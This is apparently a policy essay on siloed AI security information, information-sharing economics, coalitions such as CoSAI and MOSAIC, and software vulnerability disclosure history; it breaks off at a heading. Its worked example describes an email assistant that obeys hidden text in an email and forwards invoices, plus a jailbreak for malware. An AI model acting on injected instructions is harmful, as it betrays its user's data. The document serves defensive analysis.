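# Siloed AI Security Information and the Case for Shared Research and Open Tools

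## What AI security information is and why it stays in separate places

AI security is the protection of AI systems, and whatever connects to them, from attack, theft and misuse. It covers a model's trained parameters (its weights), which can be the result of billions of dollars of research and which a thief could copy. It also covers the products that companies build on the model, such as an assistant that reads its user's email. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda that drew on more than 20 experts, uses the term more broadly to include the use of AI to defend ordinary computer networks.

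Most of the vocabulary comes from older computer security, but the term "vulnerability" fits AI badly. A vulnerability is a weakness in ordinary software that an attacker can exploit and that a patch (a correction to the code) can usually remove. An AI flaw is a condition in an AI model or system that leads to unsafe, insecure or unintended behaviour. It may have no patch, because the behaviour can come from training, with no faulty line of code to correct. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Prompt injection is the placing of hostile instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or email, so that the system acts against its user or operator. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. The danger grows with AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools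 such as a browser or a command line. Red teaming is testing a system by attacking it with permission.

Open source also differs from open weights. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Gold (2026) points out in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that it is everywhere, and that the volunteers who often run it may lack the time and money to secure it. An open-weights model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its developer may keep the training data and code private. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running that copy, even if the developer later changes the model.

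### Five kinds of information

Guidance is the most public kind of AI security information. It includes frameworks, standards, lists of risks and recommended practices, such as the scale of security levels, up to SL-5, for deciding how strongly to protect model weights. Governments, standards bodies, industry groups and vendors write guidance and mostly publish it, so the problem is its quantity and conflicting terms. TechTarget cites inconsistent guidelines and siloed information as reasons for the Coalition for Secure AI, which launched in July 2024.

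Reports of flaws are much less public. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page makes an assistant forward its user's messages to a stranger. The researcher may report this to the developer, but the makers of rival assistants, which may well have the same flaw, probably never hear of it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which surveyed how organisations handle such reports, found little evidence that developers publish them or pass them to competitors.

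An incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised action occurred, and a near miss is an event in which either almost occurred. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to perform 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign, with people supervising. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own monitoring caught the campaign. Developers hold this kind of evidence because they can see how customers use their models, while firms that deploy AI hold evidence of what an attack did inside their own systems.

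Published attack research describes methods that may work on many systems. Early academic studies, for example, showed how to craft inputs that fool image classifiers. University groups and security vendors' research teams still produce much of this work. Tools, the fifth kind, turn knowledge into software that people can run. A tool might send a model thousands of known jailbreaks and count how many succeed. Developers build tools for themselves, vendors sell them, and some authors release theirs as open source.

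Security vendors and large enterprises observe attacks in volumes that few academics see, and governments have intelligence on foreign hackers, but neither group can easily share all it knows. Gekker and colleagues judge that public disclosures represent only a fraction of attacks, particularly against targets as valuable as the most advanced AI systems. They also write that a failure discovered by one organisation often remains unknown to others until it recurs. The experts they consulted ranked information and incident sharing as the field's second most important priority, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. The panel was small, with 14 people at the scoring workshop. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits to AI developers, so RAND, the research institute behind the paper, put it through independent review.

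### Why holders keep it back

The oldest motive for keeping security information private is reputation. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, cite a 2002 survey in which IT executives worried more about consumer confidence after a breach than about the direct financial loss. Sharing through a confidential channel helps only if the information stays private. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with CERT, the US government-sponsored centre for security reports. It claimed that CERT had passed the firm's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

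Firms also keep incident information private because of legal risk. An honest investigation can produce the document a plaintiff needs to prove negligence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI, reports that firms and their insurers bury forensic findings for this reason. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, but it is reasonable to expect the same with AI. Contracts with customers and suppliers can also restrict what a firm may disclose.

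Competition law is also a concern, because rivals who exchange information can be suspected of collusion. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly addressed this concern for ordinary cyber threats. Under the Act, private firms may voluntarily share threat information with the government and with one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). The Act exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes the exemption as a model for AI developers. It is uncertain how much the existing protection already covers. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that it does not necessarily cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Congress has extended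 the Act only through December 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and 35 business associations want it to run through 2035.

Commercial rivalry discourages sharing even where the law is clear. A handful of developers hold much of the most security-critical knowledge, and a developer that has paid to discover an attack may see no reason to spare its rivals the expense. Governments also have difficulty sharing, because a warning can expose its source and companies without cleared staff cannot receive classified intelligence. Officials must also protect what companies have told them. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on the government institutes that test advanced models, warns that detailed reports of incidents at leading developers could leak and make it easier to steal a model.

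Finally, people willing to report a problem may have no suitable place to send it. Researchers surveyed for *FLARE-AI* said they often had to fill in many forms with largely the same questions to reach everyone concerned. Banking, energy and other sectors have industry bodies for exchanging threat information, called Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), but Gekker and colleagues find that existing channels do not consistently capture AI incidents and distribute them across competing developers and their customers. They consider the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, a partial remedy with gaps in membership and depth. New channels are still appearing, including Gold Eagle, a US clearing house for software vulnerabilities found by AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* lists liability and confidentiality among the issues companies still have to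 consider before taking part.

### The economics of a shared good

Unlike most things a firm owns, security information is not used up when it is shared. A warning protects the tenth reader as well as the first. But the firm that issues the warning bears the cost while others benefit, and each firm would rather receive warnings than issue them. Economists call this free riding.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, put the argument into a model of two firms. Each firm would lose a fixed sum L in a breach and chooses its security spending x so as to minimise

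P(x, y) · L + x

where P is the probability of a breach and y is what arrives from the other firm. That quantity y equals the other firm's spending multiplied by the share of its information that it passes on, between 0 and 1. More of either x or y makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns. Without sharing, y is zero and the firm spends until its last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

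When firms share security information, each spends the same or less, provided that its partner's information makes its own next dollar of security spending less useful. The effect on security depends on how the information combines with the firm's own spending. If the information replaces that spending dollar for dollar, the firm cuts back by exactly the amount it receives and stays equally secure at lower cost. Security improves under another of the paper's formulas for the chance of a breach, P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)). If both firms face a loss of 100 and each shares three quarters of what it knows, each firm's spending falls from 9 to 4 and its chance of a breach falls from 10 to 5 percent. In a third example, security gets slightly worse. A firm with a loss of 100 cuts its spending from about 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still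 gains because it saves more on security than it adds in expected losses.

So sharing lowers the cost of security but doesn't always improve it, and these results assume that someone enforces the sharing. When each firm decides for itself how much to share, the model's only equilibrium is that neither shares anything, even without the risk of embarrassment or lawsuits. This is because a firm that shares more leads its partner to spend less on security, and so receives less information in return. Even when sharing is enforced, both firms spend less than would be best for them jointly, since neither counts the other's benefit. The paper cites a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC. These figures fit the model, but they would fit equally well if most companies had barely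 heard of ISACs.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then compete on price. Sharing carries a risk of leaks, but it can also raise customers' confidence in both products and soften price competition. If this effect on demand is large enough, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does more of both. Sharing then raises a firm's own security spending, and this effect is strongest for large firms and in competitive industries.

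The result weakens when shared information lowers a cost that grows with sales. The rival's cost per unit then falls, the rival cuts its prices, and a firm may respond to more sharing by sharing less. Sharing among AI developers could plausibly lower either kind of cost. Better advice on securing model weights saves a fixed cost, while a cheaper filter that runs on every query saves a cost that grows with use. Both papers are theoretical and call for empirical studies, and both find that firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society.

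### An invented example

Suppose one of ten developers learns of a new attack. Reporting it would cost that developer 30 in staff time, bad publicity and legal risk, and would save each of the other nine 10 (all figures are made up for illustration). The other nine would save 90 in total, so the group would gain 60. But the developer deciding whether to report would lose 30 and get nothing in return, so it does not report the attack.

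Reciprocity can make reporting the better choice. Suppose each of the ten developers learns of one such attack a year. If all report, each loses 30 by reporting and gains 90 from the nine warnings it receives, for a net gain of 60. A developer that stays silent while the others report gains the full 90, so goodwill alone tends not to keep developers reporting. Now suppose the group withholds the year's warnings from any developer it catches staying silent. A silent developer then gains 90 if it isn't caught and nothing if it is, so reporting is better once the chance of being caught exceeds one in three. That chance is hard to reach because outsiders rarely know what a company has discovered.

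Confidentiality and legal protection reduce what a developer stands to lose by reporting. Suppose that, of a total loss of 30, bad publicity accounts for 20, legal risk for 7 and staff time for 3. A trusted body that removes the sender's name reduces the loss to 10, and a law that bars the use of the report in court then reduces it further to 3. The developer still has no positive reason to report, but a small incentive is now enough, such as a useful bulletin in return or a rule that only contributors may be members. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends roughly this combination, with anonymised reports going to a government database that provides analysis to the industry. However, anonymising a warning can remove the details that made it useful. There is some evidence from ordinary cybersecurity that legal protection helps in practice. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), a review by the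 US Congress's audit office, found that measures under the 2015 Act had contributed positively to the sharing of threat information.

Payments can have the same effect. If each of the nine pays the reporter 4, the reporter receives 36 for a cost of 30, and each of the others still keeps 6. Gordon and colleagues proposed a more elaborate version in which each member pays for the losses the others actually suffer, less a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would be under ideal behaviour. This gives each firm a reason to care about everyone's security. The organiser must verify losses and know how each member's spending affects that member's risk, which Gordon and colleagues present as an extreme case. They also warn that badly designed incentives could even encourage breaches.

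### Pooling and publishing

The argument for pooling information is that it would reduce the waste seen in the example. Attackers already share tools and techniques across campaigns, as Gekker and colleagues observe, while defenders often work alone and repeatedly learn the same lesson. Models from different developers can have the same flaw, so a warning from one developer has a fair chance of helping the others. Findings also need to be shared quickly, because models change so fast that a finding may be out of date within months. Small firms and volunteer projects stand to gain most from open research and free tools, since they could never afford to discover these attacks themselves. The cases need to show whether pooled information reached people who could act on it, and whether they did.

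One argument against publication is that attackers, whom the example left out, can also learn from it. A report that saves nine developers 10 each is less clearly worth publishing if it also teaches a thousand criminals a new method. With ordinary software, defenders can usually install a patch, so the debate is about timing. Full disclosure publishes the details at once, while coordinated disclosure first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or a set period. Where an AI flaw has no patch, waiting may help little, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on other people's machines. The objection is weaker for sharing within a closed group, although the 2003 leaks from CERT show that information can escape such groups. Its strength also depends on how much attackers already knew and whether defenders can use the information. These are empirical questions,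 and the answers may differ for a jailbreak, a software bug and a testing tool.

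## Overlapping guidance and the coalitions formed to align it

On 18 July 2024, a group of technology companies announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) at the Aspen Security Forum. OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes technical standards, hosts the coalition and complained in its announcement of a patchwork of guidelines and standards that were "often inconsistent and siloed" (OASIS Open, 2024). The main founding sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz also joined as sponsors.

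In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote that the company had spent about a year forming the coalition. They said Google had published its own Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023 and wanted a forum where other companies would help put such frameworks into practice.

CoSAI began with three workstreams and later added a fourth. The supply-chain group works on provenance, the record of who trained a model, how, and whether anyone altered it afterwards. It extends SSDF and SLSA, two frameworks for ordinary software, to AI. The group for defenders is developing a framework to help organisations decide which protections to pay for as AI makes attackers more capable, and has reviewed existing frameworks from the defender's side. The governance group is writing a taxonomy of risks and controls,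 a checklist, and a scorecard. The newest group covers secure designs for AI agents. CoSAI also plans guidance on building red teams and a rubric for judging whether an organisation is ready to launch an AI product.

Anyone can contribute to CoSAI's work without paying, but its publications must be approved by a governing board on which each sponsor has one vote. Companies that build and sell AI systems therefore have most of the say over CoSAI's guidance on securing them. They know the systems best, but they may prefer controls they already meet.

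In September 2025 Google gave CoSAI the data behind SAIF, including the CoSAI Risk Map, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). Two months later CoSAI released a framework for responding to incidents and another for signing models. Signing lets users check that a model's files have not changed since the developer released them. In January 2026 CoSAI released a guide to securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The coalition had grown well beyond its founders, and had more than 45 partner organisations during 2026.

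The Risk Map is CoSAI's most direct answer to inconsistent guidance. It lists risks to AI systems, the components they affect, the controls that reduce them and the kind of organisation that can apply each control. Google's SAIF has a similar layout and marks whether a model's creator, the company using it, or both can apply a control. The Risk Map also links its entries to other bodies' guidance. For example, its entry for adversarial training and testing covers five risks, including prompt injection, and links to three countermeasures in MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI.

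Some links between the guides are missing because the guides work at different levels. The Risk Map refers to the broad categories of the AI risk framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, but leaves out NIST's older catalogue of specific security controls. A team that already follows the catalogue has to work out how it relates to the map. It is hard to tell how many teams use the map. CoSAI's GitHub page showed a modest 92 stars (bookmarks) and 35 forks (copies) for its repository, but organisations can read and apply guidance without bookmarking or copying it.

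### One attack in four guides

An example shows the trouble that overlapping guidance causes. Suppose a five-person company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email and can send replies. A stranger sends one customer an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the month's invoices, and it does. In the same week, another customer talks the assistant into writing malware. The email is usually called a prompt injection, and the malware request a jailbreak. The team looks up both events.

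The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates attackers who use a system from those who only control something it reads. Under this taxonomy, the email is an "indirect prompt injection" and the malware request is a "direct prompting attack", more precisely a jailbreak. NIST also uses the term "direct prompt injection" for cases in which a user's instructions override those of the application's designer.

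The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, ranks the ten most serious risks in applications that use large language models (LLMs). The latest edition of the ranking, published on 4 August 2026, again puts prompt injection first (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). Both of the company's events fall under prompt injection, because TechFeed lists direct and indirect jailbreaks among its main risks. According to the security vendor Invicti (2026), the new edition also widens the entry to include attacks that cross between media such as text and images, and instructions that persist in a system's memory.

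The email also involves two more OWASP entries, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it needs. SC Media places them second and third on the list. The email may also fall under OWASP's separate top ten for AI agents. OWASP released that list in December 2025, with its own numbering and an entry on goal hijacking, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

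ATLAS breaks attacks into the steps an attacker takes. It lists LLM prompt injection, with direct and indirect variants, separately from jailbreaks. Forwarding the invoices is a further step, exfiltration. The CoSAI Risk Map again uses "prompt injection" in the broader sense, since SAIF treats jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. It also has entries for rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure, and the email could go under either.

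| Guide | Hidden text in the email | Malware request | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy (2025) | Indirect prompt injection | Direct prompting attack (jailbreak) | Train models to put trusted instructions first, filter inputs, and design systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLMs (2026) | Prompt injection, with information disclosure and excessive agency | Prompt injection | Limit the damage that a deceived model can do |
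| MITRE ATLAS | LLM prompt injection (indirect), then exfiltration | LLM jailbreak | Guardrails, model alignment, usage guidelines and logging |
| CoSAI Risk Map | Prompt injection, with rogue actions and data disclosure | Prompt injection | Adversarial training and testing, and checks on inputs and outputs |

The guides differ more in the names they use than in what they advise. The leaders of the OWASP project tell developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and to strengthen the surrounding system to contain the damage. NIST gives similar advice alongside its defences for the model itself. A five-person company that rents its model from a large developer probably can't carry out the Risk Map's adversarial training, though it can still test the model. Its most useful step is probably to require the customer's approval before the assistant sends anything to a new address.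 A team that read only OWASP's guidance would find this step quickly, while one that began with model training could lose weeks.

The names matter more once the team keeps records. If it logs four emails with hidden instructions and six jailbreaks in a year, it has had ten prompt injections as OWASP and CoSAI define the term. It has had only four under ATLAS, which lists jailbreaks separately. In NIST's terms, it has had four indirect prompt injections and six direct prompting attacks. An insurer adding up such figures from many firms could easily mistake different terminology for different levels of risk.

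Labels also change between editions. OWASP's code LLM03 meant supply-chain risk in 2025 and means excessive agency in 2026, so an old record that omits the year now points to the wrong entry. The team has to choose one set of terms, note how the other guides label the same events, decide which controls come first, and recheck all of this when a new edition appears. This probably takes one firm days, and every other small firm has to do the same work.

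### MOSAIC

Much of that work is cross-referencing, which a newer coalition, MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination), wants to do once for everyone. Several bodies that write the guidance formed it on 21 April 2026 at an invitation-only forum in Arlington, according to SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). The OWASP AI Exchange, an open AI security project, convened the forum, and SANS, which trains security staff, co-hosted it. The other founding participants were NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance, the Center for Internet Security and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

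Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists two OWASP projects as separate members, the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project, which publishes the Top 10. There is therefore guidance to coordinate even within OWASP. MITRE is on neither membership list, so the coalition includes the publishers of three of the four guides that the email company consulted.

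Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange, said at the launch that the job was to connect existing frameworks, not to build another. He was more candid in an email to OWASP's board, *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP* (van der Veer, 2026), which describes the project as a lightweight platform with no new identity. At worst, he wrote, it would be a map of initiatives in a standard format, with a few issues to align, such as terminology. At best, it would broker between experts and initiatives and help the field speak with "one voice". He also asked the board to approve an OWASP repository quickly, because he did not want any of the other organisations to start one instead.

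MOSAIC is open to any mature initiative working seriously on AI security. Its members initially committed only to sharing their scopes, roadmaps and planned publications on a common platform, and to agreeing on definitions of basic terms such as safety, security and risk. The Center for Internet Security announced more ambitious goals, including best practices and help with applying them. It isn't obvious how MOSAIC can publish its own best practices without adding to the overlapping guidance.

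Its most concrete product so far is a taxonomy that links terms and controls across the participating standards. The AI Exchange developed it on OpenCRE, an open-source platform, and a beta version was online by April. The email company needs something like this, so that a developer can start from one guide and find the matching entries in others. In June 2026 the project's GitHub repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, contained a statement of purpose, a list of members, a roadmap and a guide for contributors. It had no published releases, and its front page had no agreed definitions. Two months is a short time for seven organisations to agree on the meaning of "risk", so these gaps are weak evidence about whether they will succeed.

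### Whether fragmentation causes incidents

The coalitions argue that conflicting guidance leads to security failures as well as wasted time. SANS Institute writes that real incidents result when ten respected bodies offer ten definitions of AI risk. It supports this with a survey in which 60 percent of organisations said their teams lacked the skills to defend against current threats, and 27 percent reported breaches linked to those gaps. But these figures concern skills and could be just as high if all the guidance agreed, because an untrained team can fail to apply even consistent advice.

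The rest of the evidence is testimony. Rob Lee, SANS's chief AI officer, says defenders have complained for two years that conflicting guidance slows them down, and that students get different answers when they ask which framework to follow. OWASP describes teams that combine incompatible approaches or give up and hope for the best. The claim about lost time is credible because both organisations hear from many practitioners. But they also produce guidance or training, and neither names an incident in which conflicting advice left a system exposed.

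A World Economic Forum survey that Gekker and colleagues cite has a similar limit. About 66 percent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37 percent had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment. Confusing guidance might explain some of that gap, but so might a lack of staff or managers in a hurry to launch. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar teams that followed different amounts of guidance, or follow the same teams before and after a set of guides was aligned.

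OWASP's incident data are a real advance, but they cannot settle the matter either. For the 2026 Top 10, OWASP's contributors collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify by type of risk. That classification doesn't show what advice the victims had followed.

The incident data also differed from the votes OWASP collected from practitioners. Prompt injection ranks first despite fairly few recorded incidents, with votes making up about three quarters of the weighting and the data one quarter. Practitioners may be overrating a much-discussed attack, or the public record may understate prompt injections because firms keep them private or rarely notice them. Without better reporting, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

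### What a panel of experts ranked first

In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues published the results of asking experts which projects would do most for AI security, and several of the candidates would deal with scattered guidance or information. The researchers held five scoping interviews, out of 30 invitations, and drew up a preliminary list of 60 projects. Fourteen workshop participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then added ideas and scored the projects for importance. Seven more experts rated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts in each area. They combined the results as

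cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

so that cheap and neglected projects score well.

A resource hub for AI security ranked first, with a score of 2.29. It would be a free, curated collection of tools, guidance and training material. Each entry would include its uses and the date of its last review, and a short "Start here" section would help developers who are not security experts. One person or a small team could launch it, and the email company would be an ideal user. The hub ranked first because it looked easy and few others were doing it. The panel did not expect it to change much, and its importance score was only 8.75, compared with 46.89 for the national deterrence strategy, which scored highest.

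Gekker and colleagues merged three items into the second-ranked priority, information sharing. A proposal for governments to share threat intelligence with AI developers scored 46.75. Better ways to share information across industry and government, such as an ISAC for AI, scored 37.89, and protocols for reporting incidents scored 32.50. The panel thus rated warnings from governments well above a general exchange. On cost-effectiveness, the general exchange scored 0.08, far below the hub.

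Small changes in the data could reorder these rankings. The calculation converted the workshop's five-point scale to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a five adds 90 points more than a four. If one participant had given intelligence sharing a four instead of a five, its average would have fallen by at least six points, moving it from second place to fifth or lower. The hub's lead depends on the count of existing efforts. If the researchers found none, discovering one would halve the hub's score to about 1.15, behind auditing protocols (1.74) and specifications for expert red teaming (1.27). The count covered only public work, and the researchers acknowledge they may have missed private efforts.

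The researchers recruited the panel largely through professional networks, which may have favoured people who already thought alike. Some authors also stand to gain from the results. Three work for Irregular, a red-teaming company whose staff helped design the method, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools for overseeing AI agents. The authors disclose that the recommendations on red teaming, auditing, standards and public-private partnerships match Irregular's business. They do not flag the hub or information sharing, so the commercial interest is less of a worry for those two recommendations.

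### Objections to alignment

Some analysts see the number of frameworks as a strength. In a comparison for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, West, Hubbard and Friedman conclude that frameworks differ in focus, scope and audience but complement one another. Governments use broad statements, such as the Bletchley Declaration from an international AI summit in 2023, to set common goals. Organisations use operational frameworks, such as NIST's AI risk framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, to manage risks and in some cases to earn certification.

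This argument is persuasive for documents at such different levels. It also partly explains why there are four guides to prompt injection, since ATLAS suits an analyst reconstructing an attack and the Top 10 suits a developer with little time. But writing for different audiences does not require guides to use the same word for different events. West and colleagues themselves call for more alignment, and MOSAIC's plan to link the guides would still let each one serve its own readers.

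Gekker and colleagues favour both security standards and clearer terms, but they warn that standardising language too soon can suppress useful differences in approach, and that rigid checklists become obsolete as attacks change. Changes to OWASP's list give some support to the second warning. Its 2025 edition dropped model theft and added the leakage of system prompts, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. A year later OWASP renamed that entry to cover any hidden context that an attacker can read back, so a regulation that copied the 2025 wording would already be out of date.

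Waiting is also risky, because companies can build incompatible systems in the meantime. Zenity (2026), a company that sells security for AI agents, expects this to happen with the rules for identifying agents and deciding what they may do. Several groups are working on such rules separately, and whichever rules products adopt first will be hard to replace. Definitions are easier to revise than protocols, so MOSAIC's decision to start with terminology seems sensible in this respect.

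The most awkward objection to the coalitions is that there are so many of them. Zenity mapped 18 AI security initiatives and counted at least six launches between April and August 2026. On 27 July alone, Microsoft announced a red-teaming alliance and NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group for open tools. Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 and Anthropic in eight. Seven of the initiatives address agent security, with no visible coordination between most of them. Two bodies share the name AI-ISAC, a working non-profit and a federal project that has not launched.

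Zenity recommends a small coordinating body, rather than a merger of the initiatives, to track who is working on what and point out duplication early. It concludes that at present "nobody has that job". Yet van der Veer describes MOSAIC as having a similar role, and four of the six Western bodies that Zenity names as working on agents (CoSAI, OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST) were already MOSAIC members. Either MOSAIC had done little about agents by then, or its work was hard to see from outside.

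### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), is separate from SAFE, a proposed exchange for AI incident reports.

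The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees brokers in the United States. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's (2026) Chinese-language summary of The Information's report. The effort stalled after the heads of Meta and NVIDIA publicly objected, and officials told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

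SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also spell out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises. Unlike CoSAI's work, this concerns a handful of frontier developers and involves checking them. A small company would benefit only indirectly, if the models it rents became harder to attack or if SAFA's incident reports reached it.

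The organisers have not settled whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports concern in the industry that the centre lacks the expertise and money to test increasingly complex models. SAFA might fill that gap or duplicate the centre's work. SAFA also partly overlaps with the Frontier Model Forum, which the same three companies founded with Microsoft. A person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

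SAFA would help decide which models count as "frontier" and need evaluation, and some in the industry fear that its standards could shut out rivals, especially developers of open models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. When Anthropic's chief executive asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that they could look like "moat digging", an attempt to protect the leading companies' position. As of October 2026, the companies had not announced a launch, and the rules for membership were still undecided.

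## What software security learned from publishing vulnerabilities

The coalitions mostly give general advice. They don't say what someone who finds a particular weakness should do with it, a question software researchers have argued about since the early 1990s. Both sides of the AI debate draw on that older argument and on the few quantitative studies of the question.

### Full disclosure and its critics

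At first, researchers reported software vulnerabilities privately. In 1988, after a worm crippled thousands of machines on the early internet, the US Defense Department funded a coordination centre, now known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers sent their reports to the centre, which passed them to vendors and usually published nothing until a patch existed. A vendor could leave a flaw unfixed for as long as it liked, because customers who didn't know about it couldn't complain.

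Bugtraq, a mailing list that opened in 1993, gave frustrated researchers an alternative. They posted full details there, often with exploit code, which is a program that carries out the attack. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) explains that supporters of full disclosure argued publicity gives vendors a reason to patch quickly. Supporters also argued that attackers might already know about the flaw, and that administrators who learned of it could at least switch off the vulnerable feature.

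Critics replied that published exploit code lets many criminals use flaws that few could find themselves. In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this case in an essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He blamed published exploit details for worms such as Code Red, which had infected more than 350,000 servers that July. Code Red fits neither side's argument well. Microsoft had released the patch about a month earlier, so keeping the flaw secret until a patch was ready would not have prevented the worm, but publicity had also failed to persuade the victims to install the patch.

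In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. This was a compromise: it gave vendors time to prepare a patch, but they could no longer prevent publication by doing nothing. The policy is a form of coordinated disclosure with a deadline, and most of the later argument has been about how long the deadline should be.

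### Project Zero's deadlines

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including its competitors' products. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and soon published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. After the controversy this caused, the team added a 14-day grace period for patches that vendors had already scheduled, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015).

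Later changes focused more on users. From January 2020, the team waited the full 90 days before publishing details, even if the vendor patched early, partly to give people time to install the fix. By then, vendors were fixing 97.7 percent of the vulnerabilities it reported within the deadline, according to Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy*. In 2021, the team added a separate 30 days for installation, which ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes as a cushion for businesses.

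Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* currently gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw. If a vendor releases a patch on day 47, the team publishes the details 30 days later, on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes then. A vendor that can finish by day 104 may ask for a grace period, which would move publication to day 120. When attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, because secrecy then protects users much less.

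In July 2025 the team also began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, wanted to shorten the delay between a supplier releasing a fix and the fix reaching products that use the supplier's code. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) supported the added pressure on vendors but raised the concern that notices that don't indicate severity could cause needless panic.

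The notices make it possible to check how quickly vendors fix reported vulnerabilities. By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 57 of that year's reports as fixed, with a median of 42 days from report to fix. That median makes vendors look faster than they are because it leaves out reports still waiting for a fix. Of the 46 reports whose 90-day deadline had passed, vendors had fixed 37 (80 percent) on time and three more within the next two weeks. The other six remained unfixed, and five of those concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products. The sample is too small, and its mix of products too particular, to prove that vendors have become slower since 2020.

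A fix also doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices. For 46 of the 57 fixed reports, the page lists the date the first user's device received the fix as "Unknown".

### Does publicity speed up patches?

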